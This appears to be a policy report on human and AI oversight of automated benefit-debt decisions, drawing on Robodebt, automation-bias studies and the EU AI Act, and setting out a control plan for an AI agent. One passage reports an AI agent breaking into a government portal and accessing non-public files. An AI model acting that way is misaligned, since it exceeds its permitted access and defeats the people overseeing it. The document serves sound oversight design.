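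Caseworkers who worked alone answered 49 per cent of questions correctly. Those with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96 per cent of the time, reached 76 per cent. But even on easy questions, which caseworkers who worked alone got right about three-quarters of the time, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by roughly two-thirds. The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

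Participants took a median of 37 seconds per question with the chatbot's suggestions and 38 seconds without them. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so they could check the suggestions only against their own knowledge. An agency can let its staff check suggestions against the policy manual, but they will need more than 37 seconds for each one.

Bias is even harder to catch one case at a time. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. A single biased recommendation can look reasonable, so someone has to compare outcomes across many people to detect the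 bias.

The Los Angeles results also give agencies an argument for removing the reviewer. Caseworkers rejected so much correct advice that the best chatbots would have done better alone. But advice counted as correct if it matched an answer key verified by experts. DHS officers could have matched the department's answers perfectly and still raised unlawful debts. Some decisions also require judgement, such as whether to spare a jobseeker a penalty. In response, an agency should measure how well the system and staff perform separately and together. It can also give reviewers an easier task than guessing whether the AI is right.

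### When review worked better

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a task. The main trial court in Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. A creditor can win a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond, and defendants respond in only 6 per cent of the court's debt cases. The researchers audited 188 judgments the court had granted and found that it should have refused 4 per cent of them and reduced the amount in another 10 per cent.

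The researchers' assistant used a language model to check each case against a list of legal requirements. For each requirement, it gave a recommendation and linked it to highlighted passages in the creditor's documents. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then had them review 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than students working alone, and took 26 per cent less time. When a creditor had requested more than its original complaint allowed, students with the assistant caught the problem 94 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for those without it, though that comparison rests on only 18 defects.

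The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that they would probably have avoided without it. Each group caught only three of the six problems with the record of who had owned the debt.

The assistant probably helped because case files averaged 55 pages. Finding a payment date in one could take minutes, but checking a highlighted passage takes seconds. *Trusting the Tool* cites research consistent with this, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone.

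The assistant could check only the requirements on its list, which lawyers and judges had drawn from the statute and the court's procedures. DHS might have written a list with two requirements, that the tax office had recorded income and that the recipient had failed to reply. An AI system could have found and highlighted proof of both, and the officer would have approved an unlawful debt faster.

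The way a system presents its advice matters too. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to choose which legal provision an illegal social media post had broken. One group saw a single AI recommendation with reasons, another saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, and the rest had no AI help.

| | Single recommendation | Arguments for and against |
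|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The five-point difference when the AI was right could be due to chance. If both differences are real, showing the arguments gives more correct answers overall when the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. Below that error rate, the single recommendation does better. Plausible near misses did the most damage, so a reviewer who looks only for obvious errors will miss many of those that matter.

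AI can also help an official gather evidence without recommending a result. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that drafted follow-up questions for unemployment claimants in Colorado and their former employers. Eight officials worked on 200 old claims, alternating between weeks with and without the tool. Quality assurance staff then compared the questions without knowing which had involved AI.

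All eight officials found the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per claim and did not clearly improve their questions. The two officials who said it often suggested topics they had missed did write better questions with it, so it may help some staff more than others. An agency that asked only whether officials found the tool useful would have greatly overestimated its value.

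### Time pressure and rewards

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. Correct advice led them to fix a mistake in only 29. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

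People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that when short of time, they focused on finishing the task and worried less about how the AI had produced its answer. They also checked less carefully when the stakes seemed low. A clerk handling hundreds of small debts could easily come to see each one as low-stakes, even though it may seem serious to the person who receives the letter.

Rewards can help reviewers make better decisions, but they are easy to design badly. In an experiment with 180 people, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance on AI and improved decisions, while static incentives encouraged people to pursue the reward at the expense of good decisions. An agency that pays or promotes staff for closing cases may therefore encourage them to agree with the AI.

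### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions specifically. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

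These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including decisions by public authorities about essential benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Article 14 requires more than a signature, but it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A developer could provide an override button and a warning about automation bias, and reviewers could still approve most of the wrong recommendations. TechDispatch (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists several mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and that explanations improve their supervision. *Better together*, an analysis of the Act,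 describes human oversight partly as a way to address AI bias, but the hiring and lending experiment suggests that oversight often won't do this.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. A government that copied Article 14 would therefore need to extend it to ordinary software that makes decisions about people.

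### Using a second AI system as the checker

A second AI system could examine every recommendation, which would be impractical for any team of officials. It doesn't get tired, and it can compare thousands of files for unusual patterns. But it works well only if it makes different mistakes from the first system.

Suppose the first system gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong. If the checker misses a tenth of those errors, regardless of their cause, 50 remain. But if half of the errors come from a mistaken legal premise that both systems share, the checker misses all 250 of those and a tenth of the rest, so 275 remain. If both systems were instructed to treat averaged income as proof of a debt, the checker could approve every unlawful debt and report perfect agreement.

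Using a different company's model as the checker may reduce shared errors, but it won't correct a false premise that the agency has written into both models' instructions. The checker should receive the statute, the original evidence and legal advice from someone outside the programme. It should produce its own answer before it receives the first system's.

The order matters because AI checkers can be swayed too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Telling a checker to ignore earlier claims isn't a complete solution, because suppressing their influence can also remove helpful corrections. The Polish exam study found that another AI model's marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The agency therefore has to test the checker as well,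 using files with known errors, including errors of law.

A checker can also help decide which files most need an official's attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's cases but 29.6 per cent of the second's, probably because the second was better at signalling which of its answers were doubtful. Officials should also review some files the checker has approved, or they will never find the errors it misses.

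None of this counts as human review. A checker can recommend that the agency stop a debt, but its approval shouldn't be enough to raise one.

### What a reviewer needs to do the job

Suppose an AI system recommends a debt for a former student. The official should first open the payslips or bank records and write down what the student earned in each disputed fortnight. The official should see the AI's figures and the passages it relied on only after that. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on AI when they have to decide first, although some of the pathology experts still abandoned correct answers. For long files, the official could do this only for the facts that decide the case and use highlighted passages to check the rest. If there is no evidence for a fortnight, the official has to seek it from the student or the employer, because the AI's summary of the file is not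 independent evidence.

The official also needs to know what the law requires, or a missing fact will be easy to overlook. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. Some of these cases should combine accurate figures and well-written reasons with a mistaken legal premise. A reviewer who doubts the premise should be able to refer the question to the agency's lawyers and put the debt on hold until they answer.

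An agency should time careful reviews of real files before it sets a caseload, and send out fewer debt notices if its staff can't keep up. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court had about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements, or less than 20 seconds for each. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court granted all of them, including six it should have refused because of defects.

The official must be able to change or cancel the debt. Aged care assessors lost the similar power to change the tool's results. Disagreeing with a recommendation shouldn't take much more work than agreeing with it. If only an override needs written reasons and a supervisor's approval, a busy official has a good reason to accept the recommendation. Asking for a sentence about the evidence whether the official agrees or disagrees would be fairer and would give the agency something to audit.

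Overriding the system shouldn't harm an official's career either. An official who cancels false debts will close fewer cases and reduce the programme's reported savings, so neither number belongs in a performance review. A quota for overrides would be just as bad. Green notes that some European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that the computer is in effect making the decisions. Frequent agreement could also mean that the system is usually right, which is a good reason to test reviewers with known errors.

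Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. The agency can add old files containing planted errors to their work and tell them soon afterwards whether they caught the errors, without putting any recipient at risk. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said discovering that an AI had cited a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". Reviewers should also see later tribunal decisions on debts they approved. Their overrides should go to someone who can search other files for the same error and suspend the system, because an official correcting one debt can't tell whether the AI has made the same mistake in a thousand others.

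## Writing an oversight plan for an AI decision system

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI agent to find overpayments. The agent would compare benefit records with tax records, collect payslips and bank statements, and draft 20,000 debt decisions a week. An official would then decide whether to raise each debt. As with Robodebt, a separate policy department is responsible for the Act.

The agency should write its oversight plan before it buys or builds anything, because the plan determines how many cases the agency can handle. Each of the eight steps needs one person who is accountable for it.

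| Step | Who is responsible | Evidence required | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The policy department's chief counsel | A final opinion on a full description of the system | The system has changed since the lawyers saw it |
| Ministerial approval | The minister | Pilot results, staffing and savings, signed by both secretaries | A new safeguard slows the work but the savings forecast stays the same |
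| Limits on the agent | The executive who runs the system | Tests in which staff try to make the agent exceed its permissions | Officials grant nearly every request for wider access |
| Case review | The head of the review team | Records of earnings for every disputed fortnight | Officials approve files faster than they could read the payslips |
| Notice | The head of customer service | Trial recipients who can explain how the agency calculated their debt | Most people don't reply |
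| Audit | An auditor outside the agency | A random sample checked against payslips from employers | Months pass without the auditor finding an error |
| Stopping rule | The agency's secretary | Written thresholds, set before the first notice | Officials change a threshold after a bad result |
| Records | The agency's chief information officer | Old decisions that an outsider has rebuilt from the log | The outsider can't rebuild one |

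### Legal authority

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide *Automated Decision Making* (2025) advises agencies to identify the legal authority both for a decision and for automating it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel requires express authority in an Act only where the system itself decides, but it also counts matching data, summarising a file and recommending a result as automated decision-making. The agent would do all three, so the lawyers should examine its work as well as the official's decision. The agency might argue that it needs authority only for the decision because an official will make each one, but the agent's work would still be automated decision-making.

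They also have to ask whether an official could lawfully raise the debt on the same evidence. The Attorney-General's Department has considered requiring whoever authorises or controls a system to take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions rest on information an officer could have used. Robodebt would have failed this test even when an officer applied income averaging.

The chief counsel's opinion on the new system should list every fact that a debt depends on, such as what the person earned in each fortnight. For each fact, it should state what counts as evidence and what the agent must do if there is none. In this plan, the agent stops and refers the case to an official.

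The agency should also not use the language model for arithmetic. Andrews (2022) argued in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* that government systems that make decisions about people should run on fixed rules, or that agencies should at least test the results against such rules. Here the model can find the payslips and read the figures, and an ordinary program can apply the income test with a formula that a lawyer can compare with the Act.

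### Ministerial approval

The minister should approve the system in writing and name the person who controls it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel pointed out in its November 2025 guidance that a minister can authorise a system that a secretary controls. The plan should name the secretary whose staff run the system, which did not happen under Robodebt.

The approval should also set a maximum caseload based on the number of reviewers. If an official needs 30 minutes to review a draft, 20,000 drafts a week require 10,000 hours of work, or about 267 full-time staff at 37.5 hours each. At three minutes a draft, they require 1,000 hours, or about 27 staff. Both figures assume that officials spend the whole week reviewing drafts. If leave, training and phone calls reduce that time to 30 hours, the 30-minute reviews require about 333 staff.

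Careful reviews cost little per debt, even though the total is high. If an official costs $120,000 a year and works 46 weeks, each hour costs about $70 and a 30-minute review costs about $35. DHS projected savings of about $1,270 for each Robodebt review. If the new agency's debts are real and anywhere near that size, it can easily afford to check them. If it has only 60 reviewers, the minister should approve 4,500 drafts a week and delay the other 15,500.

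The thirty-minute figure is a guess until the agency has timed officials on real files, so the first approval should cover only a pilot. The minister should also see a plan for repairing mistakes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends preparing one in advance when decisions could seriously harm people. The plan should explain how the agency will find everyone affected by an error and set aside money for refunds.

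### Limits on the agent's actions

An AI agent can access files that nobody meant it to open. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government statistics portal in June and accessed non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reported the prime minister's statement that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information. The agent came from outside the government, so the incident is weak evidence about how well an agency could control its own. But it is a good reason to enforce an agent's limits through its account permissions as well as written instructions.

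| The agent may do this alone | It needs an official's approval | It can never do this |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tax and benefit records for its current case | Contact an employer or bank | Issue a debt notice or penalty |
| Ask the recipient for payslips | Search years outside the approved period | Start or change recovery |
| Close a case if the evidence shows no overpayment | Contact someone with a vulnerability flag | Treat silence as agreement |

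Contact with employers needs approval because some people don't want a former boss to know that they were on benefits.

The agent can close cases by itself because wrongly closing one costs the government money but doesn't harm the recipient. In 2024 the Attorney-General's Department raised a similar option, in which a system would make only favourable decisions and refer the rest to a person. It warned that where the law leaves no discretion, referral might add cost and delay without changing the result. That is true only if the agency has the facts, which DHS often lacked.

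Blycha and colleagues propose that each approval cover only one described action, so an official who lets an AI agent ask a café for its March payslips has not also let it contact the bank. Under their proposal, if the agent sends officials too many requests, the system narrows its powers or requires a second approver, because people who see hundreds of requests start approving them by reflex. Software that learns from officials' past choices can tighten the agent's limits but never loosen them. If the agent creates other agents to help it, their powers can't be wider than its own.

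These rules are sensible, but Blycha and colleagues haven't yet tested how well the design works. They also accept that it can't control how carefully an official considers a request.

### Case review

The agency could have officials check every draft, only the riskiest drafts or a random few. To compare these methods, assume that 5 per cent of the 20,000 weekly drafts, or 1,000, are wrong, and that the fifth with the highest risk scores contains 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Assume also that an official who spends 30 minutes on a wrong draft catches the mistake 80 per cent of the time, while an auditor who spends two hours on each file catches every mistake.

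| Method | Files checked a week | Staff | Wrong drafts caught | Wrong debts raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 20,000 | 267 | 800 | 200 |
| Risk-based review | 4,000 | 54 | 480 | 520 |
| Random audit | 300 | 16 | About 15 | About 985 |

On these figures, risk-based review catches 60 per cent as many mistakes as full review with a fifth of the staff, but that result depends on the risk score. If the score is unrelated to what causes the mistakes, the highest-scoring fifth of the files contains only a fifth of the wrong drafts. Officials then catch 160 and the agency raises 840 wrong debts. The score could do worse than chance if the agent assigns high confidence to an unlawful method.

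The agency should therefore review every draft that would create a debt, because it has to prove each debt and a low risk score is not evidence of what someone earned in March. Risk scores are still useful for deciding which files to review for an hour instead of 30 minutes, and which of the agent's closed cases an official should reopen.

A random audit catches too few mistakes to protect individual recipients, but the agency needs one to estimate how many mistakes officials miss in a full review. Without an audit, the agency in the table would know about the 800 mistakes its officials had caught but not about the other 200.

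### Notice

Before deciding, the official should send the recipient the proposed debt, with its fortnightly figures, their sources and the calculation.

An explanation may not be enough for someone who wants to challenge an automated decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among the resolved cases, people who had obtained evidence about how the system treated them succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without it succeeded in one of 11. As Stewart acknowledges, people with strong cases are probably more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed, so these figures don't show that the evidence caused the success. Still, all four resolved cases in which people had a detailed explanation but no evidence failed.

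Stewart proposes that people should be able to check the data an organisation used, compare their treatment with similar cases, and change an input to see whether the result changes. They would have 30 days to ask and could run up to 50 tests.

This test would work well for benefit debts. If a former student kept the year's total earnings the same but moved the shifts to different fortnights, the debt should usually change. Under Robodebt it would have stayed the same, so anyone who ran the test could have discovered that the system ignored when people earned their money. Stewart is mostly concerned with results that change when they shouldn't, but for an income test, a result that doesn't change when it should is just as informative.

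For fraud detection, Stewart would allow access only through intermediaries such as licensed representatives, because fraudsters could use the tests to learn how to avoid detection. In a benefits agency, only the method of choosing cases needs that protection, though the agency might be tempted to describe its whole system as fraud detection. The income test is in the Act, and nobody can evade it just by understanding the calculation.

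The agency should also tell the wider public which decisions it automates. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* recommends that agencies publish a list of these decisions, with easy-to-understand examples, even if the software is as simple as a calculator.

### Audit

An auditor needs surprisingly few files to discover that a system is very bad. If a share p of debts is wrong, the chance that n random files include at least one wrong debt is

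1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of debts that are wrong | Files needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A clean result from a small sample is not very reassuring, though. If 5 per cent of debts are wrong, a random sample of 14 files will contain no wrong debts almost half the time.

A large sample can also miss a problem in a small group. Suppose labour-hire workers are 2 per cent of cases and a fifth of their debts are wrong because the agent misreads their payslips. That is 80 wrong debts a week, but a random sample of 299 files from the whole caseload has a 30 per cent chance of including none of them. A random sample of 14 files from that group alone would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The auditor should therefore also sample separately from groups that are likely to have unusual records. One of these groups should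 be people who didn't reply, since Robodebt did most of its damage to them.

These calculations assume that the auditor can recognise a wrong debt. An auditor who repeats the system's method will miss any errors in that method. Auditing Robodebt by averaging the same tax records again would have found no errors, whether the auditor checked 299 files or all 20,000. The auditor must get payslips or equivalent evidence directly from employers or banks, apply the legal test in the chief counsel's opinion, and work out the debt before seeing the agent's figure. If the auditor doubts the legal test itself, a lawyer who did not write the opinion should check it.

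The auditor should choose the sample, because an agency that picks its own files can leave out those that might reveal problems. The Attorney-General's Department suggests that audits could also detect changes in legislation. At each audit of this system, the auditor should compare the program's formula with the current Act. That check might have caught the unlawful jobseeker cancellations after Parliament changed "must" to "may".

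### Stopping rule

Some mistakes should stop the system the first time they occur. One is raising a debt without evidence for a disputed fortnight. This counts as a mistake even if the amount turns out to be right, because the agent was supposed to refer the case. Others are an error in the agent's instructions and any access to files outside its permissions. The agency suspends that type of decision until it knows how many other people the problem could affect. If the cause was one misfiled payslip, the suspension might last a day.

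Scattered mistakes need a numerical threshold. Suppose the agency will tolerate overstating 1 per cent of debts by more than $50, which at full volume still affects 200 people a week. The auditor checks 300 randomly chosen debts each week. The table gives the chance that one week's sample will trigger a suspension.

| Wrong debts needed to suspend | If 1% are wrong | If 3% are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
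|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 35% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 8 or more | 1% | 68% | 98% |
| 16 or more | Almost zero | 2% | 43% |

With a threshold of four, the agency would suspend the system in about one week out of three even if it was meeting its target. Each suspension would delay about 19,800 correct debts. The agency could recover that money later, but repeated false alarms would give officials a good excuse to ignore the audit.

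A threshold of 16 is much worse for recipients than a threshold of eight. If 3 per cent of debts were wrong, the system would run for an average of 49 weeks before the audit triggered a suspension, and the agency would have raised nearly 30,000 wrong debts. With a threshold of eight, the system would run for an average of about a week and a half, and the agency would raise about 900 wrong debts. Eight is a reasonable choice because it would produce a false alarm only about once in 87 weeks. An agency with a different sample size or target would have to redo the calculation.

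Stewart found a similar trade-off when choosing how much a score must change before a person can appeal. About 40 per cent of tests went to review under a sensitive threshold, compared with about 8 per cent under a looser one.

The audit also takes time because employers have to find the payslips. If it takes three weeks and 3 per cent of debts are wrong, the agency will raise another 1,800 wrong debts before it sees the result. The agency should therefore not collect any of a week's debts until the auditor has finished that week's sample.

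A suspension should stop new notices and the recovery of existing debts that the same fault could have affected. The auditor should be able to order a suspension without the secretary's permission. The secretary can restart the system only with the auditor's written agreement, after a new sample of 300 contains fewer than four wrong debts. A system with a 1 per cent error rate would pass that test about 65 per cent of the time, and one with a 3 per cent rate only about 2 per cent.

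### Records

If a former student disputes a debt three years later, someone has to be able to find out what the agent did. Andrews recommends recording the events that led to a decision, the data, the legal basis and the decision itself. An agent needs a longer log, because it chooses what to look for and whom to contact.

| Part of the log | What it records |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent, any agents it created, the model version, its instructions and the official responsible for it |
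| Authority | The section of the Act, the legal opinion, and the permission or approval for each action |
| Evidence | A copy of every document the agent opened, including those it didn't use, and searches that found nothing |
| Actions | Every message, request and reply, with times, and every attempt that the system blocked |
| Calculation | Earnings for each fortnight, the source of each figure and the version of the formula |
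| Review | What the official saw and when, the official's own figures, any changes and the reasons |
| Outcome | The notice, objections, appeals, corrections and refunds |

The log needs to include unused documents because a log of only the evidence behind the debt would hide a mistake like DHS excluding people's own fortnightly reports.

Ordinary security logs cover only part of this. Blycha and colleagues note that current software can confirm that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had authority to give that permission. They propose registering each agent to an identified legal person and recording each approval against a named official. They also warn against approving actions in a chat program, because people can edit or delete messages, leaving no reliable record of what they authorised.

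The agency has to keep the model as well as the log. Stewart would require organisations to let the person affected have tests run on the version that made the decision. If they no longer have that version, the presumption would favour the person. This rule is fair for benefit debts because the agency controls the records and has to prove the debt. A language model may give a different answer when rerun, so the log must also contain the original output. It should include the model's explanation too, although this doesn't prove how the model reached its answer.

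Stewart proposes keeping logs for three years. That is too short for this agency, since Robodebt went back about five years. The agency should keep each log for as long as it can recover the debt or the person can challenge it. The logs will contain a lot of private information, so the agency should restrict who can open them and record each time somebody does.

Every quarter, someone outside the team should pick 20 old debts and try to rebuild them from the logs alone. If a log is too incomplete to support a debt, the agency should withdraw the debt and check others from the same period.

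### When to refuse automation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman considers automation inappropriate if it would breach administrative or privacy law, make decisions less accurate or significantly undermine public confidence. DHS would have insisted that Robodebt passed all these tests, so the minister needs conditions that are harder to dispute. The minister should refuse to let the agent draft debts if any of the following is true.

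- **The evidence doesn't exist.** If the pilot finds that recipients, employers and banks can't supply earnings records for most cases, a better model won't help.
- **The savings depend on rushed reviews.** If the proposal makes money at three minutes a file but loses it at 30, the agency can't afford to prove the debts it wants to collect.
- **The supplier won't cooperate.** The Ombudsman's office advises that hiring an outside company doesn't relieve an agency of its duties. A supplier that won't preserve old model versions or let the auditor test them makes some of those duties impossible to meet.
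- **The agency can't undo the harm in time.** A refund six months later is little use to someone who couldn't pay the rent.

When the law requires judgement about someone's circumstances, such as whether to waive a debt because of hardship, officials should also decide without a draft from the agent. The agent can still gather the bank statements and medical letters.

If the agency refuses to let the agent draft debts, it could still use the agent to find payslips that show people owe nothing, or to look for people it has underpaid.
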